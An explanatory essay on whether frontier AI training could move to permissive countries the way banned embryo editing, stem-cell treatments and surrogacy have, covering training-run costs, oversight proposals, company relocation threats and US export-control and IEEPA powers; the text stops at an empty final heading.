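# Whether frontier AI training could move to permissive countries as banned biomedicine has

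## How banned biomedicine moved abroad, and what a frontier training run needs

Regulatory arbitrage means avoiding one place's rules by doing an activity in another place that allows it. Shipowners do this when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia, and banks do it when they book business through lightly supervised subsidiaries. In medicine, it usually means that patients or doctors travel from a country that bans a fertility technique or an unproven treatment to a permissive state, meaning one that allows the activity or does not police it.

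Governments have begun writing rules for developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make each model in one very large computation, called a training run. If a country restricted training runs, a developer might train a model abroad and bring it back, much as a couple might go abroad to conceive a child through a treatment banned at home. How far the comparison holds depends on what the medical cases needed and what a training run needs.

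### How people get around a medical ban

Most laws apply to what people do within a country's own territory, so the country whose rules someone wants to escape (the home state) loses much of its control once the work moves to another country (the host state). The American ban on gene-edited babies is narrower still. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its spending bills, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The rider stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, from considering clinical studies involving edited embryos, and nobody can lawfully start a pregnancy with one without the FDA's permission.

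In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely explained that no federal statute forbids editing human embryos. He said that most states, including California, allow the laboratory work, and that the FDA gains jurisdiction only when someone puts the embryo into a woman. A company can therefore legally do years of research in San Francisco and go abroad only for the transfer, which is a short procedure.

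A country can try to apply its bans to citizens who go abroad. In 2024, Italy made it a crime for Italians to arrange surrogacy in another country. Such laws are unusual, and they are hard to enforce against a couple who come home with a baby and say little about how it was born.

The traveller then needs a host country. *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (Gerut, 2025) reported that 70 countries outlaw embryo editing or block it through funding restrictions. More than a hundred others do not, though many of them have no law on it rather than one that permits it. A lack of specific rules can be enough for clinics to operate. *Online marketing practices of regenerative medicine clinics in US-Mexico border region* (Chavez, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used web searches to confirm 76 clinics in Tijuana selling stem-cell and similar treatments, at a time when Mexico had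 no rules specific to applying them. Thirteen claimed a licence from the Mexican regulator, but only one matched the official list by both name and address.

Often the patient travels to avoid a ban, which the legal scholar Glenn Cohen calls "circumvention tourism". Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019) use the term in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, their study of British scientists, fertility doctors and regulators. Sometimes the provider travels instead. In one scenario at the study's London workshop, clinicians from a country with a ban worked through a fertility clinic in a more lenient country.

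Finally, the result comes back to the home country as a treated patient, a finding that other laboratories can use, or a child. A senior fertility doctor at the workshop worried about a child born abroad who returns to Britain and needs care and follow-up from the National Health Service. The home state would then have to deal with the consequences of a procedure it no longer controls, and if the edit is heritable, those consequences pass to the child's descendants as well.

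### Cases, and hosts that changed their minds

Couples from rich countries that banned surrogacy went to India, where, as Rosemann and colleagues recount, they could hire a surrogate cheaply. Another example is mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after his team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico. The FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique the following year, when the child was more than a year old. Clinics in countries without rules now sell it routinely, according to an investigation by the health-news outlet STAT.

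*The malignant niche* (Sipp, 2017) describes a third case, that of Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado firm that sold patients their own bone-marrow cells after growing them in culture. In 2012 the FDA won a permanent injunction against the product. The firm moved only the banned service to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and kept offering a same-day version, without the culturing step, in Colorado.

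The stem-cell trade also shows that people do not go abroad when the rules at home are lax. Sipp writes that the first firms were American and European, and that after prosecutions closed several of them, a second wave set up in developing economies to serve locals and foreigners. The business later returned, and by 2016 researchers had counted more than 350 companies selling unproven stem-cell treatments at 570 sites in the United States. Many of them relied on an exception for cells that a doctor removes and returns in the same operation.

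Host countries also stop allowing these practices. India and Thailand both closed commercial surrogacy to foreign couples in 2015, after scandals that embarrassed their governments. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and later criminalized implanting edited embryos. An embryo business that depends on a foreign government's tolerance can lose it within a year or two, usually because of the case that made the country famous.

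### What such work costs

An embryo-editing laboratory would fit in a few rooms. In September 2026 Cathy Tie, who runs the New York start-up Origin Genomics, showed reporters hers for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The equipment on view was an incubator, a microscope connected to a monitor, and a tank of liquid nitrogen holding four tubes, each with room for up to ten embryos. Origin uses the embryos for research and does not make babies, but the clinical step would need little more equipment. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley who opposes the enterprise, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that clinicians would rely on established in vitro fertilization (IVF) to make an embryo, then inject the editing molecules and transfer the embryo to the mother. This work needs an embryologist, a fertility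 doctor, and someone who can design the edit.

The prices are of the same order. Lucas Harrington, a biochemist who has since founded an embryo-editing company, once guessed in a blog post that editing might come to cost $2,000 to $5,000 a cycle. That is a hope for a mature product and excludes research costs. Stem-cell clinics advertise actual prices, which vary widely. Sipp reports tens of thousands of dollars for a course of treatment at offshore clinics in the 2000s. In Tijuana, Chavez and colleagues found a mean of $3,692 a session, or $1,551 without two outliers. Only 17 Tijuana websites gave prices, so neither figure deserves much weight, but a San Diego sample averaged $1,523, and the difference between the cities was not statistically significant. Some patients evidently crossed the border for reasons other than price, and clinics on the Mexican side offered a wider range of unproven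 treatments.

Going abroad helps most with speed. Max Berry, co-founder of a company called Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that with good funding "you could probably get this done" in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months, Undark reported. Around the same time, three professional societies for cell and gene therapy estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take much more than a decade. Greely guesses that a responsible regulator could approve it after about ten years of well-funded work. Most of the difference between two years and ten is safety research, and a host state that does not require it saves the company its largest expense.

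### Preventive and the United Arab Emirates

The best-documented current case is Preventive, the San Francisco company that Harrington announced in October 2025. Harrington trained in the Berkeley laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and he had already co-founded Mammoth Biosciences with her. Preventive is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It has raised about $30 million, the largest known investment in the field according to a news excerpt republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group. Preventive says it aims to find out whether doctors could safely edit embryos to prevent severe inherited disease.

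In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* gave a different account of the company's plans. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that Preventive was working toward the birth of a child from an edited embryo, and that its executives had said privately that they had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. The reporters had also seen correspondence in which the company looked for places that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. According to Slashdot's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned in the US*, which quotes the article at length, Preventive announced its funding after the newspaper had begun asking questions.

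Harrington denies the central claim. Katherine Long, one of the three reporters, acknowledged on KQED that he had called the story about the couple inaccurate. He wrote to KTVU that Preventive focuses "exclusively on laboratory research" and is not involved in any clinical applications. The company has also pledged not to move to human use unless extensive research establishes safety.

Both accounts could be true, since a company may do only laboratory work today and still ask where it could one day go further. But California already allows the laboratory work, so a search for permissive countries makes most sense if somebody at the company was considering pregnancies, or at least research that would lead to them. That is an inference from the law, and only the reporters have seen the correspondence that is the evidence for the search. Long said on air that they had been unable to find out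 how an Emirati operation would work, or whether its clients would be Americans. In September 2026 NPR still described Preventive as a San Francisco start-up. The company reportedly explored arbitrage, but nobody has shown that it went further.

The company's investors include Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The household of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also invested, though accounts differ on how. Glazer and colleagues name Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, as backers, while Long spoke of Altman's family office. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) says that Altman supports the company through Mulherin, who made the investment. The head of a leading AI developer therefore has a personal connection to a company that has reportedly looked for a way around an American ban, but this is not evidence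 of what OpenAI would do if the United States restricted AI training.

The *Journal* describes embryo editing as legal in the Emirates, and Abu Dhabi wants to attract gene-editing companies. At an industry convention in 2026, its health department signed a memorandum with Mammoth, the company Harrington co-founded with Doudna, agreeing to supply the regulatory framework for trials in the emirate, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi pushes ahead in genomics with landmark gene-editing partnership* (2026). Those trials would treat patients who have already been born, and nothing in the announcement concerns embryos. Abu Dhabi might welcome embryo editing next, or might refuse it to protect its reputable gene-therapy business.

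Bootstrap Bio has talked of running trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies, according to Undark. Tie's Origin Genomics has promised to operate only in the United States and wants Congress to lift the rider. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told NPR she fears that "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

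### What a frontier training run consists of

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training finds the weights, starting from random values. The developer gives the model a piece of text with the next word hidden. The program predicts the word, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of words. A later phase rewards the model for good answers and successful work on tasks, and developers now use a good deal of computation on that phase too.

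Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The operations run on AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. American export rules, which require a government licence to send advanced chips to certain countries, rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so the H100's is about 16,000 (990 times 16).

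Chips in a training run reach perhaps a third of their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 9,600 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's and New York's laws on frontier developers begin to apply. Finishing in 100 days would take about 35,000 H100s.

The chips also have to work together. At each step, every chip handles a share of the text or a part of the model, and all of them must combine their corrections before the next step can start. Engineers therefore link them with very fast cables and normally house them in one data center. Developers can split a run between sites, but this takes more engineering and slows training. With servers, networking and cooling included, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 35,000 of them draw roughly 50 megawatts day and night. Actual frontier runs are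 often larger than this example.

At around $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about a billion dollars. Renting them for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost some $170 million, five to six times what Preventive has raised in total. That would pay for one successful run, but not for the failed and experimental runs before it. These are round numbers for an older chip, and the same work would take fewer of the newer ones.

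A frontier training run also needs staff and data. The published credits of frontier models list hundreds of people, many of them specialists whom rival companies would gladly hire. The data is easier to move than the staff. Ten trillion words or word-pieces, at about four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few disks.

The trained model is even easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Anyone with the file and enough chips to hold it can run the model.

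Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Each request is separate, so a single server or rack can handle it without waiting for thousands of others, and a company can spread its inference over many buildings and countries. Companies have reason to place inference near users, because customers want quick replies and some require that their data stay within their own borders. A training run doesn't serve customers, so a developer can train a model wherever it finds chips, power and permission, then serve it from somewhere else.

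### What made the medical version easy

Six features of the biomedical cases did most of the work, and each is something that a training run may or may not share.

- Small size. The forbidden act involved a handful of people and one or a few patients, and a single birth was a complete success.
- Low cost. Thirty million dollars is the record for embryo editing, and an individual patient could pay for a stem-cell session from savings.
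- Low visibility. Tie asked reporters to withhold her laboratory's address, and a building with an incubator in it gives nothing away. The world learned of He's edited twins only after their birth. Clinics that advertise are easy to find, of course, but they advertise because nobody is coming to close them.
- Inputs available anywhere. IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, and the equipment and skills exist in most countries. There is one control on a tool itself: the Broad Institute, which licenses several CRISPR technologies, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification (changes that descendants inherit). A patent licence binds a company with investors more tightly than it binds a rogue clinic.
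- A willing host. Mexico's rules had a gap, the Cayman Islands accepted a subsidiary, and India was content with surrogacy until it changed its law.
- A portable result. The patient or the child flies home, and the home state has no practical way to undo what happened.

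## The view that strict rules would push training abroad

A model trained abroad can be brought home at least as easily as a patient treated abroad or a child born there. The argument is that if one country restricts frontier training on its own, developers will train elsewhere, and the country will end up with the same models but no say in how companies made them. AI companies use this argument against regulation, and some researchers who want more regulation share this worry.

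### What the companies have told governments

OpenAI (2025) used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. The phrase referred to one of China's advantages over the United States, not to companies moving abroad. American states were writing their own AI laws, and had already introduced 781 bills that year. State officials can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so an American developer would bear costs that a Chinese rival avoids without relocating. OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, and cited SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as an example.

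OpenAI came closer to predicting relocation when the British government consulted on how copyright should apply to AI training. The company wrote in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that investment in AI infrastructure "will flow to jurisdictions with regulatory environments that encourage AI development", and that talent would gather where training takes place. It reasoned that large projects tie up money and people for years, so companies choose countries whose law clearly allows the work. Its example was Stargate, its $500 billion plan for American data centers, which it credited to copyright exceptions such as fair use. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes and disputes a plainer line from the same response, in which OpenAI said that companies decide where to train by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure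 cost, and ease of compliance".

Other statements are vaguer. Google told the White House that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition in AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The trade association ACT warned in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies European rules on digital markets. In a survey by the British start-up network Tech Nation, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, though moving a headquarters is not the same as moving training runs.

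Critics of AI companies also expect them to seek out places with lax rules. Chinmayi Arun, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025), argues that capitalism drives the major AI companies to experiment on vulnerable people in "permissive regulatory environments". She is more concerned with the people on whom companies test their products than with where the chips are located.

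### The same worry among people who want regulation

The most careful version of the argument comes from researchers who want governments to watch training runs more closely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments work through compute providers, the companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that rent out data-center capacity. Providers would keep records of their largest customers, check what those customers were running, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Biden's order took a first step by requiring American providers to report any foreign customer who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

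Heim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their proposal. If one country acted alone, even one with as much of the cloud market as the United States, providers and their customers would have a reason to move to countries with lighter rules. Moving would be fairly easy because the large providers already run data centers in many countries and customers reach them over a network. The strict country would lose market share and therefore some of its ability to see who was training what. Developers of the riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave. Some governments might also compete for the business, as Ireland did by attracting multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

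They propose a club in which countries that adopted the oversight rules would get advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies could restrict exports to countries that refused. A similar arrangement already works in banking, where access to the American financial system depends on meeting international standards against money laundering. The club would work only while its members controlled the supply of the best chips.

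Heim and colleagues describe how strict rules could push training abroad, but they do not estimate how much would leave. They call for research on how strongly companies would respond to oversight and what would persuade them to stay.

### The game between a government and a company

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat the problem as a game played in turns. A government first decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, each company chooses whether to comply or evade. If a company evades, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that still finds the rules too costly can withdraw from the country's market.

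The embryo and surrogacy cases follow the same steps. After John Zhang went to Mexico, the FDA only told him to stop marketing his technique, whereas Italy extended its surrogacy ban to cover surrogacy abroad.

A company deciding whether to train abroad will consider how its government would respond. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a rule costs a developer $100 million, and that training abroad costs an extra $60 million. If the developer is sure that its government will tolerate the move, it leaves and saves $40 million. If there is a probability *p* that the government will apply the rule to the foreign-trained model anyway, the expected cost of leaving is 60 + 100*p* million dollars, which exceeds the $100 million cost of staying once *p* is above 0.4. In this example, a government that companies think more likely than not to apply the rule to models trained abroad would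 keep the training at home, perhaps without ever having to do so. The threat has to be more credible when moving is cheaper. If training abroad costs only an extra $10 million, *p* must exceed 0.9.

Within a single country the game can end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate.
- Companies comply and adapt their products.
- Some companies comply while others evade, and the government lives with the gap.
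- Companies withdraw from the market.

There are four more between countries. Each country may keep its own regime and tolerate some evasion. Governments may harmonize their rules. One large market may in effect set the rules for everybody, as the European Union did when Apple adopted USB-C charging ports worldwide. Or countries may insist on separate systems despite the drawbacks. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the journal article behind the game, describes the central choice as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, since a country that closes every loophole also cuts itself off from others. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to act separately in areas such as data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate in some cases.

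The game assumes that governments and companies weigh costs and benefits, that a government can tell when a company is evading, and that the company wants something the government can withhold, usually access to its customers. It also assumes that a rule mainly protects citizens from products sold to them, which fits chatbots better than the most dangerous uses of a frontier model. If a developer trained a model abroad and never sold it at home, someone could still use it to attack the home country's computer networks. The game would count the developer's withdrawal as protection, but it would not protect citizens from that attack. The summary gives no probabilities for the game's endings. In its example of arbitrage, the Trump administration's deregulation encourages companies to move to the United States. Strict American rules could reverse that flow only if another country had chips and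 power on the American scale.

### Why training moves more easily than inference

A training run needs to be near a supply of electricity and little else. GPT-4 was trained on a supercomputer that Microsoft built in Iowa, while the researchers worked in San Francisco. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its large cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. A signal takes at least 170 milliseconds to travel from London to Sydney and back through optical fibre. A user would notice that delay in a conversation that needs many such trips, but it hardly matters to an engineer checking on a run that lasts 100 days, because the chips exchange their corrections to the model inside the building.

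Inference also has to continue for as long as people use the model, while a training run ends. A developer that rents chips abroad for three months needs the host country's goodwill for about that long, a much shorter time than surrogacy clinics needed India's. But the data center must already exist, since building a large one takes a year or more.

British copyright law provides a rare example of developers training elsewhere and then serving a country that restricts training. The law covers only copying that takes place in the UK. In December 2024 the UK government wrote that leading developers were training in countries with clearer or more permissive rules instead of in Britain, which harmed small British firms that could not afford to do the same. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the think tank Onward, reports that even the London company Stability AI has said it trains entirely outside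 the country. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability in London, it dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The judge then held that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy, a point that Getty sought to appeal.

So a developer can train under one country's copyright law and sell under another's. It is much less clear whether the law drove the training away, because the United States also had more chips, money and specialist staff. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers expected most training to go to the most permissive jurisdictions, but they called their evidence on copyright's effects "limited and uncertain" and doubted that reform would bring much investment. Some consultation respondents wanted British law to cover models trained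 overseas, which would be the enforcement step in the game. Britain tolerates the evasion for now, and the government replied that any new enforcement must not deprive the country of access to the latest technology.

### Reasons to build abroad without any safety rule

Developers may go abroad for reasons unrelated to AI regulation, such as access to electricity. A training run on 35,000 H100s draws about 50 megawatts, and companies now plan sites that would draw many times as much. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility serving northern Virginia's data centers, warned that the largest new ones could wait up to seven years for a connection. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October that state-by-state processes had become "one of the biggest barriers" to building the energy infrastructure that AI needs.

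Residents object to data centers' noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year. In August 2026 temporary bans reached Texas, where OpenAI built its first Stargate site. A company that one county turns away can usually try another, so a local ban sends few projects overseas. Bans covering several large states at once would leave companies fewer alternatives.

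The need for foreign money could also draw training abroad. OpenAI cannot pay for Stargate, its $500 billion data center plan, out of its own revenue. The project's first investors included SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Foreign investors may want some of the data centers in their own countries, as the Gulf states do.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, mainly because of the electricity and land they use, and did not start again until 2022. Developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which went from almost no capacity to one of the largest clusters in Southeast Asia in about four years. Singapore's restriction was not an AI rule, and the customers stayed close by, but it quickly moved a great deal of computing into a neighboring country.

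These pressures make it harder to settle later whether regulation caused a move abroad. An American developer may open a data center in another country to get power or capital, and its lobbyists may still blame regulation. A site built for power or capital also makes it easier to evade a safety rule later, since the developer already has chips, contracts and staff there.

### How much oversight costs

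The relocation argument depends on strict rules being burdensome, and Abiri says that industry exaggerates the burden. He points out that China, which American companies present as the unregulated rival, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. The search company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. He says later models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. By March 2025, China had registered 346 services.

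Abiri also draws on other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and participants won approval 40% faster than usual and raised more money. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set fixed timetables and let the agency charge companies fees. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and immigration and labor laws, and much less to its digital regulation.

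This evidence is uneven. Firms admitted to a supervised testing scheme may already be better than average. The survey he cites to show that investors want clear rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI. He accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, as a case where compliance cost more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks.

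Even so, he makes a good case that not all regulation will drive developers out. A documentation or testing requirement that costs a few million dollars is a poor reason to move a $170 million run to another continent. He has weaker evidence that a strict rule wouldn't drive them out, because every regulator he praises was deciding how companies could do something that was already allowed. The FDA's faster reviews don't help an embryo-editing company, since Congress forbids the agency to consider its application. A cap on the size of training runs would put an AI developer in a similar position.

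### Threats to leave, and what happened next

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Altman had objected to treating models like GPT-4 as "high-risk", and the final Act did not automatically put them in that category.

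The argument came up again the next year in California, over SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, answered that leaving would not exempt developers, because the bill covered any that did business in California. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

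Some companies have carried out threats to leave. In 2020, after a county closed Tesla's California factory during the pandemic, Musk said he would move the company's headquarters out of the state, and in 2021 he moved it to Texas. The factory stayed, and in 2023 Tesla opened an engineering headquarters in California. Google closed its search service in mainland China in 2010 because it would no longer censor results. More often, companies hold back a product. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then made changes and restored access.

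Altman threatened to stop serving customers, and Kwon predicted that people would leave the state. Neither said that OpenAI would move a training run to another country to avoid a safety rule. Their statements are weak evidence of whether it would, since a company gains if legislators believe such a warning and loses little if it later stays. The fact that OpenAI stayed is also weak evidence, because legislators dropped or softened the provisions it disliked, so it never had to choose between leaving and obeying them.

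Better evidence would come from private plans, such as the correspondence in which Preventive reportedly looked for countries that allow embryo editing. The nearest equivalent in AI is a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and the state's attorney general let the restructuring go ahead the next month. That dispute was about corporate control of a charity's assets. None of the rules at issue in these American and European disputes would have stopped the companies from training.

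## The view that frontier developers cannot leave the United States

If a rule did stop a company from training, moving abroad would work only if the company's own government let it leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that Washington would probably refuse. The essay considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether, perhaps because of a strict safety law or a feud with the administration.

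One such feud occurred in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually keeps for Chinese telecoms firms such as Huawei, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). A CounterPunch column, *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026), urged AI companies to move to any country that would promise not to interfere with them in return for investment and taxes, but did not explain how the companies would get their chips out of the United States.

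### What a company would have to take with it

A company that wanted to be independent would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property (mainly its model weights, code and training methods). If it only opened a headquarters in Paris and kept renting American data centers, as one reader of the essay suggested, the US government could order the cloud provider to cut it off.

The president has the least control over staff. The author concedes that individuals could probably leave with their private money, and has told readers that American staff could probably join foreign companies. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral, the leading French developer, and the US government did not object. The government can restrict some of what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred them from supporting advanced chip factories in China without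 a licence. But the law behind that rule concerns weapons and military uses, and applying it to a chatbot company in Canada would be a stretch. China goes further and restricts overseas travel by some of its AI researchers, according to Wang and Gewirtz in *State control*.

The argument therefore depends on chips, money and intellectual property. The author doubts that departing staff could compete with their former companies using only what they remember.

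### Moving your own chips is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations, which count "sending or taking" an item out of the country as an export even if nobody sells it. A company that flew its own H100s to Dubai would therefore need a licence. Shipping these chips to close allies such as Britain has generally not required one, so the government would have to widen the rules to stop a move there, which it could do without asking Congress. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agency decisions in court, although they can still bring constitutional claims.

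The department can also act against one company without writing a general rule, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

On June 12, 2026, the department used one to order Anthropic, an American AI developer, to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order also covered its foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first time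 the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The episode is strong evidence that the executive branch can act against a developer within a day, but weaker evidence that such an order is legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mainly questions whether a user abroad who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. The regulations cover the "release" of technology, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside them. The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence users without explaining what military-intelligence use the models served. These doubts matter much less for a company that flies chips abroad, which is an export in the ordinary sense.

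Model weights are an intermediate case. Rozenshtein considers them the part of an AI model that best fits export law, because they are the technology itself. But the essay's claim that moving intellectual property abroad would be illegal needs a qualification, because the Trump administration dropped the Biden-era control on weights in May 2025. The government would first need a new rule or another letter. A company could move its weights abroad within hours, and the government could punish it with a letter sent the next morning but would not get the file back. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which chips have and files do not.

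An export control on weights would also work against keeping talent in the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein points out that the control would therefore shut out many of a developer's own researchers.

### Freezing the money

The second power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents mostly use for sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president can freeze property or block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

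Any company that relocates has to make transactions with foreigners, such as leasing a building, paying suppliers and transferring funds to a new parent company. The author argues that the president could block each of these transactions even if no chips left the country. Breaking such an order is a crime. In 2023, President Biden used the same law to restrict American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Foreign banks would be unlikely to help a company get around an order, because every major international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States. A developer under an asset freeze would struggle to pay its employees.

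The first difficulty is that the threat must be foreign. The president would have to argue that an American company's departure is a danger from abroad, even though the company and its chips are still in America and its complaint is about American politics. The author expects courts to accept that frontier AI outside American control is such a threat, which is likely, since judges have rarely second-guessed a president's declaration of an emergency.

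The Supreme Court did limit the law in February 2026, when it struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority held that the president's power under the law to "regulate" imports does not include taxing them. The majority contrasted taxes with the other powers in the same clause, such as blocking and prohibiting, which it said cover "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The Redwood author briefly dismisses the ruling, arguing that tariffs are taxes and a ban on leaving is an absolute restriction. The majority's reasoning supports this argument.

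The ruling leaves some risk for the government. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices wrote that a president needs clear permission from Congress before using an old statute for a new power of major economic importance. Lawyers for a departing company would argue that nobody had used IEEPA to stop an American company from emigrating. But only those three justices joined that part of the opinion, three others would have upheld even the tariffs, and freezing property has always been the law's purpose.

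On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that companies building AI data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", and added that he had not yet told his own officials about it, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). Congress imposes federal taxes, as Fakti's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* notes, citing Axios. After the tariff ruling, IEEPA may well let a president forbid an American company to build a data center abroad, but it does not let him tax the company for building one.

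### The exemption for information

The essay does not discuss the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using IEEPA to control the export of "informational materials", a category Congress wrote with books, films and recordings in mind. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exemption when they temporarily blocked the first Trump administration's attempts to ban TikTok.

Model weights might qualify for the exemption, since they are information and a company could send them abroad as easily as a film. The company Legion Legaltech raised the exemption in a lawsuit over the June directive, and the Harvard Law Review essay treats the claim as arguable. The counterargument is that people read books and watch films, but nobody reads a trillion numbers, so weights are more like a machine part than a publication. The exemption also excludes some material that other export laws control.

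The CounterPunch columnist argues more broadly that AI models are code and that courts have ruled code is speech. He cites *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, which concerned encryption source code that a mathematician wanted to publish. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the ruling is a weak legal basis for exporting weights.

Even if the exemption covered weights, it would not cover chips or bank accounts, so a company might win the right to send its model abroad and still have no money or computers there to train the next one.

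### Why a company could not slip away

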